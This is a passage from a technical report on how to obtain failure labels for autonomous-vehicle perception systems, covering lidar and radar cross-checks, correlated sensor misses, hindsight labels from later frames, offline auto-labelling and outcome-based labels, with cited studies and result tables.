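Clustering matters because an image box also covers everything behind the object. Suppose 12 lidar points inside a pedestrian's box lie on the pedestrian at 20 m and 20 lie on a wall at 30 m. Their mean distance is 26 m and their median is 30 m, so a program that uses either would label a correct estimate of 20 m as a failure. Bogdoll and colleagues had the same problem when they transferred boxes around unusual objects from camera images to lidar points. They selected the points in the wedge of space behind each box, clustered them, and still had people inspect the result.

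Step 5 has a weakness even with clustering, because a cluster shows that something is there but not what it is. A detector of cars and pedestrians should ignore a bush, for example. The program must either run a trained lidar detector, which makes its own errors, or restrict the labels to what it can determine from geometry. The 2019 method works without object classes partly because geometry is enough to determine whether the ground is free.

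Radar offers a different set of measurements.

| Part of the camera's output | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Accurate to centimetres if enough light returns | Accurate to decimetres, also in fog |
| Direction | Accurate to a fraction of a degree | Often only accurate to a few degrees |
| Speed | Usually needs two sweeps and a match between them | Measured at once, but only towards or away from the radar |
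| Class | Needs a trained detector | Very hard to tell |
| Small or distant objects | Few points or none | Strong echoes from metal, weak ones from people and plastic |

At 50 m, a direction error of 4 degrees shifts the measured position sideways by 3.5 m, about the width of a lane, so radar can confirm that a car is 50 m ahead but not which lane it is in. A pedestrian who crosses directly in front of the car has almost no speed towards the radar, so the radar can't confirm that they are moving. Most engineers rely on lidar for precise positions. According to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025), the top 67 methods on the detection leaderboard of nuScenes, a public driving dataset with cameras, lidar and radar, all used lidar.

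Lidar can miss objects that fall between its beams. A scanner with 32 beams spread over 40 degrees leaves about 1.3 degrees between neighbours, which is 23 cm at a distance of 10 m and 1.1 m at 50 m. At 50 m, a traffic cone 70 cm tall can stand between two beams and return nothing. Bogdoll and colleagues found that many small or distant objects in nuScenes, which uses such a scanner, have few or no lidar points. If the camera detects a cone that the lidar missed, the program records the correct detection as false.

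Using mismatches between sensors to choose recordings for human review is less risky than turning them directly into failure labels, because a reviewer can discard a false mismatch before the predictor is trained on it. Bogdoll and colleagues cite a 2021 Tesla talk on using mismatches between radar and camera detections to select recordings, but note that such industry demonstrations are hard to evaluate without published details.

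### Disagreements that are not failures

Timing errors produce false disagreements even when both sensors measure correctly. If a lidar and a camera record an approaching car 50 milliseconds apart and the distance closes at 20 m/s, the two measurements differ by 1 m. Offsets of this size arise easily, because a lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds per sweep, while the camera takes its picture at a single moment. Software can correct every point for the motion of the car carrying the sensors, but not for the other car's motion unless it knows that car's speed, so if each car drives at 10 m/s, half the error remains.

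When a car turns, a time offset between its sensors also causes misalignment for stationary objects such as parked cars and buildings. A car turning at 30 degrees per second rotates by 1.5 degrees in 50 milliseconds, which shifts objects 20 m away by about half a metre. A predictor trained on uncorrected labels could wrongly learn that cameras fail on bends. The wheeled robot in the 2019 experiment mostly avoided this problem because it moved slowly and both of its sensors recorded at 30 frames per second. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same procedure would work at 100 km/h.

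Calibration errors don't depend on speed. If the assumed angle between camera and lidar is wrong by 0.2 degrees, a point at 50 m lands about 17 cm to one side. At the edge of an object, where the depth jumps, even this small shift can produce an apparent depth error well above a threshold of 1 m. With a focal length of 720 pixels, 0.2 degrees is 2.5 pixels, and a person half a metre wide at 50 m is only 7 pixels wide, so about a third of the lidar points on the person land on the background. If that background is a wall 20 m behind the person, each of those points produces an apparent depth error of 20 m.

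False failures caused by misalignment collect along poles, branches and the outlines of cars. GA-Net also had genuine failures on poles, trees and the edges of cars in the simulator, where alignment was perfect. On a real vehicle, a misaligned reference and a weak depth network would produce the same pattern, and a developer would have to check the calibration to know which one the predictor had learned.

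For the tilted camera in the earlier pedestrian example, by contrast, the label "failure" is correct. Even a tilt of 0.2 degrees would make its software place an object at 50 m about 57 m away, and the perception system would keep making this error in use. Recalibrating the camera before computing the labels would remove the failure label.

Two sensors in different positions also have different views past obstacles, an effect known as parallax. For example, suppose a camera is 1.3 m above the road, a lidar on the roof is at 1.9 m, and a parked car 5 m ahead has a roof 1.45 m high. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall stands behind the parked car, 15 m from the sensors. The camera's line of sight over the car's roof is 1.75 m above the ground at that distance, so the pedestrian is hidden. The lidar's line is at 0.55 m, so its beams reach most of the person. When projected into the image, those lidar points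 fall on pixels that show the parked car, so a correct depth estimate of 5 m appears to be wrong by 10 m. Programs can reduce this problem by keeping only the nearest lidar point in each small area of the image, but this discards the only evidence of a pedestrian who is relevant to the planner.

Missing and misleading returns are faults of the reference itself. A laser beam passes through a glass door and returns from the wall behind it, so a camera system that correctly reports the door is marked as giving a false positive. Dark surfaces reflect little light. For an object wider than the beam, the returning light falls with the square of the distance, so paint that reflects 5% returns as much light from 50 m as paint that reflects 80% returns from 200 m. A black car may therefore be missing from the reference at a distance where a white one is still clear, and the predictor may learn to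 flag reports of distant black cars as likely errors.

Radar can report objects that don't exist. An echo that bounces off a guard rail on its way back has travelled farther and arrives from the wrong direction, so the radar reports a ghost vehicle beyond the rail. The camera system correctly reports nothing there, and the program records a missed object. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, mentions that large metal plates on the road can also confuse radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor faults, includes one in which unsynchronized frames interact with delayed radar echoes and duplicate a target. In a hypothetical case from *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets*, interference from a power transformer makes the radar place a braking car much too far away.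 A camera system that got the distance right would then receive a failure label, even though the radar made the dangerous error.

### Failures that both sensors share

Someone who reviews the recorded failures will find the false disagreements, but anything that both the second sensor and the system under study miss is never recorded. The value of a second sensor therefore depends on how often the two fail together.

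A common argument holds that cameras, lidar and radar rarely fail together because they work on different physical principles. Weast, writing for the chip maker Intel, builds a safety case on this argument. If a camera system and a combined radar and lidar system each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is better than Weast's target of once in 10 million. But if just 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, joint failures occur about once in a million hours. That is a hundred times as often as independence would imply and ten times as often as the target allows. Weast offers no measurements of how often failures coincide.

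In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects, though for ordinary misses, not rare dangerous ones. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes validation set and recorded which of 187,544 annotated objects each one found. An object counted as found if a detected box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.3, seen from above. From their counts, one can compare how often both detectors missed an object with how often they would have if their misses were independent.

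| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Share of camera misses that lidar also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 76% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 58% |

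The misses are not independent. Distance explains part of the overlap, since far objects are hard for both sensors, but joint misses are more common than independence would predict within every distance band, and by the largest factor close to the car. The likely causes affect both sensors despite the differences in how they work. A parked van hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, and a small object gives both little to measure. Annotation errors may also contribute, because a box drawn around nothing counts as a miss for both detectors.

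If the lidar detector supplied the labels, 58% of the camera's misses would go unrecorded, as the last column shows. If the labelling rule also counted camera detections with no lidar counterpart as failures, 28% of the recorded failures would be objects that the camera had found and the lidar had missed. For traffic cones, the lidar detector does worse than the camera it is meant to check, finding 44.5% of them against the camera's 47.0%.

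These percentages depend on the two detectors and the matching rule. A pedestrian's footprint is perhaps 70 cm across, so a camera system that detects the person but misplaces them by 40 cm is scored as having missed them. When Cao and colleagues substituted stronger detectors, fewer objects were missed by both. Developers who label recordings offline can use a larger lidar model than a car could run, or lower its confidence threshold, and would probably do better than the table suggests. They can also restrict lidar labels to cases where they are reliable. For cars within 30 m that returned at least 50 lidar points, both detectors succeeded in 89% of cases. For cones and pedestrians with fewer than five points, the most common outcome was that only the camera found the object, so a missing lidar detection there is poor evidence that the camera was wrong.

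Cao and colleagues left weather out of their analysis because a tag for a whole scene can't explain why the camera detected one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next. Fog is the clearest case of a shared cause of failure, and simple optics gives a rough estimate of its effect. Over a distance d, fog reduces the contrast of a camera image by the factor e^(−αd), where α describes the fog's density. Laser light travels out and back, so the lidar's return falls by the factor e^(−2αd). In fog with a visibility of 50 m, defined as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, α is about 0.06 per metre. At 30 m, the camera then keeps about 17% of its contrast and the lidar about 3% of its usual signal. The same droplets scatter the light both sensors use, even though the sensors work differently. Radar waves are much longer than a fog droplet is wide and lose little strength, so radar is the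 better check in fog, though it measures direction only coarsely.

When fog blinds both sensors and both report free ground, the 2019 procedure records a true negative. Patches of grey fog then enter the training set labelled as successes, and the predictor learns to rate the camera as reliable in fog. A later section works out how such labels change the predicted probabilities. In 2019, Rabiee and Biswas described lidar as accurate "in various weather conditions", which is more true of darkness and light rain than of dense fog.

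Two methods that process data from the same sensor share even more sources of error. Bogdoll and colleagues searched for failures without annotations by comparing two lidar models that detect moving objects. One model learned from human labels, while the other predicts how each point will shift between two sweeps and subtracts the car's own motion, so their weaknesses differ. The motion-based model reports too many moving objects when the car turns or crosses a speed bump, and it often classifies fast oncoming motorway traffic as stationary. If a program labeled every contradiction as a failure of the label-trained model, without human review, the predictor would learn to raise alarms at speed bumps.

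Bogdoll and colleagues also tested how well contradictions point to unusual objects, using 1,412 annotated lidar frames. The two models' outputs contradicted each other on only 26% of the points on such objects, and 13% of all contradictory points lay on one. These figures don't directly measure the quality of failure labels, because an unusual object isn't necessarily a model failure, but they show that the signal is weak even where objects are hard. The signal almost disappeared on the nuScenes frames, which Bogdoll and colleagues attribute mainly to the different sensor setup. Neither model can detect an object that returned no laser light.

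A partial remedy is to label a moment as a success only if a measurement from the reference sensor confirms the perception output. A lidar return from a wall 40 m away shows that the beam's path to the wall was clear. A missing return isn't evidence either way, so points without a return would get the label "unknown" and stay out of the training set. This removes many of the false successes in fog, on black paint and between widely spaced beams, but it leaves the predictor with few examples from those conditions.

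## Labels from later frames

In the dense fog of the earlier example, a person keeps 17% of their contrast in a camera image at 30 m but 55% at 10 m. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers those 20 m in two seconds, so the recording often contains a good view of someone whom every sensor on the car missed at first. Other obstructions pass as quickly, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, or a robot turns and the glare on a wall disappears. Comparing the earlier output with the later view gives a hindsight label, without an annotator and often without a second sensor.

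### Carrying a later estimate back

The later view comes from a different place and time, so a program has to convert it before comparing. Let x̂(T) be an estimate of the state at a later time T, and let H be the function that turns a state at time T into the state at time t. The error of the original output is then roughly

e(t) ≈ F(z_t) − H(x̂(T)).

Suppose a car's stereo camera reports a parked van at 63 m at time t. The car drives 45 m straight ahead and then measures the van at 15 m. In this case H only adds the 45 m back, which puts the van at 60 m at time t, so the original output was 3 m too far.

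Rabiee and Biswas write the formula for software that keeps revising its past estimates. They take the state at an earlier moment, as revised with everything recorded up to time t, carry it forward to t, and do the same subtraction. Both versions rely on the assumption that an estimate of a given moment gets more accurate as later data comes in.

A stereo camera measures depth more accurately from a later, closer view. Its depth error is about Z²σ/(fB), where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the two cameras and σ the error in matching their images. With f = 720, B = 0.5 m and σ = 0.25 pixels, the error is 2.5 m at 60 m and 0.16 m at 15 m. Odometry, the vehicle's running estimate of its own motion, adds further error. If that is 1% of the distance driven, it adds 0.45 m over the 45 m between the two views. The later estimate, carried back to the 60 m frame,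 is then off by about 0.48 m in total, roughly a fifth of the original error. Waiting until the distance is below about 17 m gains nothing more, because the odometry error then grows faster than the depth error shrinks.

### Visual localisation, step by step

Rabiee and Biswas applied the formula to visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which estimates a camera's path while building a map of its surroundings. Their system, IV-SLAM, builds on a popular program called ORB-SLAM. The first stage, the front end, picks out small distinctive spots in each image, called features, and matches them between frames. The back end then works out the camera's path and the position of each feature in space, called its map point. The perception system under study is the front end, and its output is the pixel position of every matched feature.

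1. Optimise the trajectory. A procedure called bundle adjustment shifts the camera positions and map points together until the map points, projected into the images, fall as close as possible to the matched features.
2. Project each map point, in its revised position, into the image from time t.
3. Record the reprojection error, the distance in pixels between the projected point and the place where the front end located the feature.
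4. Compare the estimated camera motion with the motion from a lidar-based SLAM program, and keep only stretches where the two agree under a chi-squared test at the 5% level.
5. Interpolate between the scattered features with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an error value and an uncertainty for every pixel. The result is an error map of the image.
6. Train a network to predict the error map from the image alone, leaving out pixels where the interpolation is too uncertain.

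The error in step 3 is u − Π(Tp), where u is the feature's position as measured by the front end, p is the map point in the coordinates of an earlier camera position, T is the camera's estimated motion since then, and Π is the projection into the image. The test in step 4 scales the difference between the two motion estimates by its expected spread. For a motion with three position and three rotation components, the test rejects a stretch when the squared result exceeds 12.6, which random error alone would cause 5% of the time.

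Without step 4, some labels would be reversed. Suppose the sun is behind a robot, so its shadow falls on the floor ahead and stays at the same place in the image. If a quarter of the features lie on the shadow's edge, the optimisation follows the other three quarters, and the shadow features correctly get large errors. If most of the features lie on the shadow, the best fit is a robot that is standing still, so the shadow features get small errors and the floor features get large ones. The lidar comparison removes such stretches, and with them the most severe failures. Rabiee and Biswas argue that this matters little, because the same shadow also causes errors in many frames where enough other features keep the path correct.

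IV-SLAM's back end uses the predictor's output to limit the influence of unreliable features, not to raise alarms. Each feature has a limit θ, and error beyond that limit counts less than it otherwise would. For a predicted error c between 0 and 1, the limit is θ_max(1 − c)/(1 + c), so a feature with c = 0.5 gets a third of θ_max. The label stays a number throughout, so nobody has to choose an error threshold τ.

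Rabiee and Biswas compared IV-SLAM with the original ORB-SLAM on two public datasets, on more than 60 km of simulated city driving, and on more than 7 km that a wheeled robot drove around a campus over a week.

| Test data | Position error, ORB-SLAM | Position error, IV-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (road) | 0.77% | 0.77% | No failures | No failures |
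| EuRoC (small drone) | 5.64% | 4.74% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Simulated city | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| Campus robot | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |

The benefit is largest where localisation is hard. On EuRoC, most of it comes from one of eleven sequences, where the position error fell from 14.9% to 7.9%. ORB-SLAM was slightly better on four others. The campus figures probably understate the gain, because the position error covers only stretches where the program kept track of its position, and ORB-SLAM lost track in more of the difficult places. IV-SLAM failed more often than ORB-SLAM on two simulated drives, where fast turns left few matched features and the back end rejected some of them as unreliable.

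Better localisation is indirect evidence about the labels. Simulation allowed a more direct test, because the true reprojection errors are known. Sorting the features by predicted reliability put the accurate ones first far more often than a random order did. The network had also learned to rate shadows, reflections, lens flare and pedestrians as unreliable, although nobody had listed these as causes of error.

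### Missed objects from broken tracks

A missed object has no estimated position to revise, but a program can still notice the miss if the detector found the same object in another frame. Ramanagopal and colleagues used a tracker, which links detections of one object across frames and predicts where the object should appear next. A track became a candidate miss if no detection in the current frame matched its prediction with an IoU of at least 0.5. They also shifted each detection in the right-hand image of a stereo pair into the left-hand image, using the median offset between the two images inside the box, and treated shifted boxes without a matching detection as candidate misses.

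Many candidates are false. The tracker may have drifted off the object or made a duplicate track, and a false detection in one frame creates a candidate in the next. A classifier filters the candidates using 11 features, including position, size, confidence, overlap with other boxes and, if there is a track, its length. The team trained the classifier on cars in 12 sequences from a video game, which provides the true positions automatically, and tested it on 92 other game sequences and on real recordings from KITTI.

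The results are average precision scores. Without the classifier, every candidate counts equally, so the score is the share of candidates that are real misses.

| Detector | Test data | Tracks, before filtering | Tracks, after | Stereo, before filtering | Stereo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Game | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SSD | KITTI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Game | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
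| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | Game | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| RRC | KITTI | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

RRC is the most accurate of the three detectors and gives the cleanest candidates, probably because it makes fewer false detections. The two kinds of candidate mostly reveal different misses.

These scores don't cover misses that never became candidates, but another result allows a rough estimate of those. When Ramanagopal and colleagues added the flagged cars to RRC's detections on KITTI, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 84.0% to 87.5%. If nearly all boxes were correct before and after, the method recovered about a fifth of the cars that RRC missed. The same calculation gives about 11% for SSD and 4% for Faster R-CNN. By these estimates, most misses would still enter a training set as "no failure".

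The tracker uses only earlier frames, so it can flag a missed car only if the detector has already found that car. Suppose a parked car is visible from 70 m but the detector first reports it at 50 m. At 10 m/s and ten frames a second, the detector misses the car for 20 frames in a row, and a forward tracker flags none of them. When a vehicle is moving, misses usually come before the first detection, because most objects ahead get closer. Ramanagopal and colleagues themselves mention a car that pulls out of a driveway and goes undetected for the first ten frames, by which time a collision may have happened.

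Running the tracker backwards through the recording adds boxes in the frames before an object's first detection. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023) do this with lidar data in *Once Detected, Never Lost*. Their program first tracks every object forwards, continuing each track through frames without a detection. It then returns to the start of each track and extends it into the past with a motion model, on the reasoning that the object must have existed before it was first detected. The researchers warn that the added boxes are inaccurate and include many false ones, so a second network refines all boxes of a track together, using the laser points from every frame.

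### Auto-labels from whole recordings

Fan's method is a form of offline auto-labelling, which produces reference boxes from complete recordings. Qi, Zhou and colleagues established the approach at Waymo, a self-driving car developer, in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021). Their program processes recordings of about 20 seconds in four steps.

1. Detect objects in each frame with a large model that is too slow to run in a car.
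2. Link the detections into tracks.
3. Collect all laser points that belong to each track.
4. Estimate the boxes again from the collected points. A parked car gets a single box for the whole recording, based on all the points merged. For a moving object, a network estimates each frame's box from a window of earlier and later frames.

Merging helps because each frame shows a different part of the object. A laser scanner behind a parked van measures only its rear, and ten seconds later it may measure the side and the front. In a comparison on selected recordings, Qi and colleagues found their labels as accurate as those of human annotators or slightly better. *DetZero* (2023) reports a further gain of about four to five points of average precision over both sets of labels on five recordings. According to Fan and colleagues, experienced annotators work in a similar way, first labeling an object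 where its shape is clear and then carrying the box over to frames with only a few points.

To obtain failure labels, a developer would run the car's own detector frame by frame, as it would run on the road, and match its output to the offline boxes using the same rules as for human annotation. All three teams built their labels to train or evaluate detectors, so they don't report how accurate failure labels from this comparison would be. The method does seem to reduce the amount of human annotation needed. In one experiment, the *DetZero* team trained its program on 79 annotated recordings and then used it to label another 719.

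An average score can hide the omissions that matter most here. *DetZero* reports that its labels include fewer pedestrians than human labels do, omitting hard, distant ones, for example. A detector trained on these labels made fewer false detections as a result, but the same omissions cause errors in failure labels. If a detector misses a distant pedestrian who is also missing from the offline boxes, the miss is labeled "no failure". Fan and colleagues report that their program completely misses only 0.48% of vehicles, but this figure doesn't cover pedestrians.

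### Short-range sensors reached later

The later measurement can also come from a simple sensor that works only at close range. *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (Nava, Guzzi and colleagues, 2018) used a small wheeled robot with a camera and five forward-facing infrared sensors, which detect objects up to 5 or 10 cm away. If the robot drives 10 cm straight ahead and an infrared sensor then detects an object, the earlier camera image gets the label "obstacle 10 cm ahead". The program repeats this for 31 distances from 0 to 30 cm.

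Two rules keep bad labels out. The program searches only within a limited time before and after the image, so that odometry errors can't build up, and it requires the robot to have come within a set tolerance of the position in question. If the robot never did, the label is "unknown" and isn't used in training. In 90 minutes the robot collected 50,000 labelled images without supervision.

Nava and colleagues used these labels to train an obstacle detector, not a failure predictor. To produce failure labels, a program would compare an existing detector's output at time t with the later infrared reading. This reference would be unusually independent of the camera, since neither wheel odometry nor an infrared sensor depends on how the camera is mounted. Which errors get labeled would depend on where the robot drives. A robot that steers by its detector runs into the obstacles the detector misses,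 which yields labels for those errors, but it steers around falsely detected obstacles, so those errors go unlabeled. Nava and colleagues' data-collection program avoids this problem by steering with the infrared sensors alone. When the robot meets an obstacle, it backs away by 30 cm and approaches again in five different directions, which provides images of the obstacle from many distances.

### Boxes for frames without a detection

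Tracking and auto-labelling both rely on boxes that a program computes for moments without a usable measurement. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang et al., 2026) measured how accurate such boxes are. It found that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes return no lidar or radar signal at a given moment, and it extended the annotations to cover them. If an object reappears, the paper interpolates by fitting a smooth curve between the object's last sighting and its next one. If the object never reappears, the paper extrapolates with a traffic forecasting model or simple equations of motion.

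To check the result, they removed stretches in which the object was visible, reconstructed them, and compared the reconstructed boxes with the original annotations. Overlap in the table is the mean IoU of the boxes viewed from above.

| Reconstructed boxes | Mean position error | Overlap | Error below 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 0.24 m | 0.88 | 96% |
| Extrapolated | 0.56 m | 0.72 | 90% |
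| Unseen for 0–2 s | 0.14 m | 0.84 | 97% |
| Unseen for 2–4 s | 0.52 m | 0.74 | 89% |
| Unseen for 4–6 s | 1.11 m | 0.68 | 84% |
| Object standing still | 0.05 m | 0.90 | 100% |
| Object moving straight | 1.09 m | 0.61 | 79% |
| Object turning | 0.85 m | 0.62 | 87% |
| Vehicles | 0.73 m | 0.80 | 88% |
| Pedestrians | 0.37 m | 0.62 | 91% |

The mean error over all reconstructed boxes is 0.50 m, but just over half of the boxes belong to stationary objects. For moving objects, the mean error weighted by their shares is about 1.0 m. With an error threshold of 1 m, 21% of perfectly correct outputs for objects moving straight would count as failures.

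Interpolation is more accurate because it uses a later sighting, but it supplied only 11,000 boxes, compared with 119,000 from extrapolation. The check covers only visible stretches, and nobody can verify that hidden road users move the same way. Papais and colleagues exclude sudden hidden manoeuvres from the scope of their labels, so a cyclist who brakes behind a truck and stays there gets a box that keeps moving.

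They allow for the growing uncertainty when they match predictions to these boxes. The extra tolerance is αt + βvt + γat², where t is the time since the object was last seen, v and a are its speed and acceleration at that moment, and the coefficients depend on the type of object. A pedestrian who was walking at a steady 1.4 m/s and has been out of sight for 3 s gets 1.4 m of extra tolerance. In failure labelling, the same formula could define a band around the threshold in which the label is "unknown".

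A separate question is whether missing a fully hidden object should count as a failure at all. Fan and colleagues delete boxes that contain no laser points, to match the way people annotate, while Papais and colleagues keep them. If hidden pedestrians count, the predictor may learn to treat a van parked beside a crossing as a reason for caution, which is useful to a planner. But it also learns to raise alarms about scenes where the detector could not have done better. Papais and colleagues record whether each box was observed, interpolated or extrapolated, so users can choose whether to count hidden objects.

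### How hindsight labels go wrong

If the detector misses an object in every frame, the object never starts a track, so neither a forward nor a backward tracker can flag it. Even a few such objects can account for many misses. Suppose 1,000 objects are each visible in 20 frames. The detector misses 980 of them in 5% of their frames, for 980 misses, and misses the other 20 in every frame, for another 400. Hindsight labels then omit those 400, which are 29% of all misses and come from the objects that the detector handles worst.

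Errors in the vehicle's estimated motion enter the label through H. Rotation errors matter most for distant objects, because an error of 1 degree shifts a point 60 m away by about 1 m. How far back a later frame can be used to label earlier ones therefore depends on the platform. ORB-SLAM's rotation error on KITTI was 0.25 degrees per 100 m, while on the campus robot it was more than 0.5 degrees per metre, which reaches 1 degree within about 2 m.

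If the object moves, H must also include its motion. A program that treats a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s as stationary is wrong by 4.2 m after three seconds. Qi and colleagues sort objects into static and moving before estimating the boxes, and report more than 99% accuracy for vehicles. Fan and colleagues consider this sorting harmful, partly because pedestrians often stop and start. If the program mistakes a slow-moving car for a parked one, it gives the car a single box for the whole recording and wrongly labels correct detections at either end of the car's path as failures.

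IV-SLAM treats every map point as fixed, so it assigns large errors to features on a walking pedestrian even if the front end located them with pixel accuracy. These labels suit localisation, because such features do cause errors in the back end, but they would be wrong for a pedestrian tracker that uses the same features.

A track can also join two different objects. A pedestrian walks behind a parked van and enters a shop. Two seconds later, someone else comes out on the other side of the van, and the tracker treats the two as one person. Interpolation then fills the gap with positions behind the van, so at ten frames a second the program records about 20 misses of a pedestrian who wasn't there. Ramanagopal and colleagues name crowded scenes with crossing paths as a weakness of their method.

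Smoothing hides errors because the revised estimate usually includes the output being checked. If the reference is the average of five neighbouring frames, a single output that is 1.2 m off shifts the average 0.24 m in the same direction. The measured error is then 0.96 m, so with a threshold of 1 m the label is "no failure". If all five frames have the same error, the measured error in the middle one is zero. Leaving the checked frame out of the average fixes the single-frame case but not the lasting error. In IV-SLAM, interpolation between features has a similar effect within an image, since one badly located feature among many good ones hardly shows in the error map. Trackers that discard very short tracks as noise also remove real objects that were visible for only half a second.

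### When later estimates repeat the mistake

Comparing an estimate with one from a later frame reveals an error only if the error changes between the two frames. An error that both estimates share cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as it does when comparing two sensors.

The tilted camera from the earlier example causes a smaller distance error when the pedestrian is closer. It places a pedestrian who is 12 m away at 14 m. After the car has driven 7 m closer, the same tilt places the pedestrian at 5.3 m instead of 5 m. Adding the 7 m measured by wheel odometry to this later estimate gives 12.3 m for the original distance. The measured error is therefore 1.7 m, and the frame is correctly labeled "failure". Comparison with the hand-drawn image box had not revealed this error.

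A scale error is harder to catch. If the stored gap between two stereo cameras is 10% too large, every distance comes out 10% too long. The pedestrian appears at 13.2 m instead of 12 m, and later at 5.5 m instead of 5 m. With wheel odometry, the carried-back distance is 12.5 m, so the measured error is 0.7 m, although the true error is 1.2 m. If the car also estimates its own motion from the same stereo cameras, the 7 m it drove is measured as 7.7 m, the carried-back distance is 13.2 m, and the measured error is zero. It therefore helps to take the motion in H from a different sensor than the one under study.

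Recognition errors can last as long as the object is in view. A detector whose training data contained no wheelchair users may miss one at 30 m and again at 5 m. A detector may also mistake a person on a poster for a real one in every frame. A dirty lens affects later frames as much as earlier ones, whereas fog, glare, motion blur and obstructions often clear within the recording.

A different and larger offline model can catch some of the lasting mistakes. Rabiee and Biswas suggest slow methods that reconstruct the whole scene in 3D from all the recorded images. They also consider whether a predictor might fail on the same inputs as the network it monitors, and reply that recognising that an image is too dark is easier than estimating depth from it. That is plausible if the predictor is trained on correct labels. But if the detector missed the wheelchair user in every frame and the result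 is labelled "no failure", the predictor learns to reproduce the wrong label, even if its task is easier.

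## Labels from what happened to the task

If a car's detector misses a wheelchair user in every frame and the car keeps driving towards them, the safety driver brakes and the log records a takeover, which a developer can use as an outcome label. Developers can also get outcome labels without a takeover, by checking whether the robot's plan would have led to a collision or by comparing the software's decisions with what a human driver did on the same stretch of road.

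### Plans that would have been wrong

In forest experiments by Daftry and colleagues, a drone estimated depth from a single forward camera and chose among 78 flight paths, each 5 m long. On data-collection flights it also carried a stereo camera. The team ran the planning software simultaneously on the depth estimates from each camera, and each run classified every path as free or blocked. They used the stereo results as the reference, so the training target for an image was the share of paths for which the single-camera result matched the stereo result.

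The reference in this method comes from a sensor, and only the error measure comes from the planner, so the labels have the usual weaknesses of a second sensor. The planner filters the errors for relevance. An error of 2 m in the distance to a tree 20 m away does not change the verdict on any path, because no path reaches that far. An error of half a metre on a trunk 4 m away can change the verdict on several.

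The filter is coarse, because every path counts equally. Suppose the single camera misses a thin trunk that blocks 4 of the 78 paths. The image scores 95%, even if the planner picks one of those four and the drone crashes. If the camera instead reports 40 free paths as blocked, the score is 49%, although the drone may still have plenty of safe paths.

Daftry and colleagues collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They sorted the test images by predicted reliability and plotted the average depth error of the most reliable share as that share grew. Random sorting would give a flat curve, and perfect sorting a curve that starts low and rises as worse images are added. The predictor did clearly better than random sorting. It also did better than sorting by the depth estimator's own variance, which was close to chance for the least accurate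 of three estimators. However, the predictor had learned from verdicts on paths, so these curves show that depth error and those verdicts are related but don't test how well it predicts wrong verdicts.

In test flights at 1.5 m/s, Daftry and colleagues measured how far the drone flew before the pilot had to prevent a crash. With the predictor, it averaged more than 1,000 m, or about 11 minutes, and the benefit was largest among dense trees. Some of this benefit may come from the sideways movement that followed each alarm, since such movement makes it easier to estimate depth from a single camera. They report no flights with randomly timed alarms, which would have separated the effect of the movement from the effect of predicting failures.

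Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply a similar check to cars in *CorrectAD*. They label a recorded scene as a failure if a car following its planned path would come too close to a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier marked by human annotators within the next few seconds. In the nuScenes validation set, which has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, they counted 22 failures by a planner called UniAD. UniAD handles perception and planning in a single network, so a developer can't tell from the label which of the two went wrong.

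The other road users in this check follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the planner brakes for a phantom object, the recorded car behind doesn't slow down, and the program can register a collision that a real driver would have avoided. The check counts only collisions, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so a plan that leaves the lane or breaks a traffic rule passes.

### Departures from a human driver

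Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, needed neither a second sensor nor annotated objects. They trained a driving model on recordings from Swiss roads to predict the steering wheel angle and speed from camera images, four times a second. On recordings that the model had not trained on, they compared its output with what the human driver had done. With A for the human's steering angle, S for the human's speed, and Â and Ŝ for the model's values, a moment counts as a failure if

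|A − Â| ≥ T_a or |S − Ŝ| ≥ T_s.

The failure predictor then learned to predict whether a failure would occur now or within the next two seconds. Hecker and colleagues trained it with three threshold settings. For each setting, they calculated what would happen if a human took over for a fixed share of the driving time, at the moments with the highest predicted risk. They compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same share of time.

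| Thresholds | Safety gain, 10% manual driving | Safety gain, 25% | Safety gain, 40% | Failures avoided at 25% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h, 5° | 6.9% | 19.0% | 34.9% | 37% |
| 3 km/h, 7° | 23.1% | 64.7% | 116.2% | 54% |
| 5 km/h, 10° | 52.5% | 153.7% | 349.9% | 70% |

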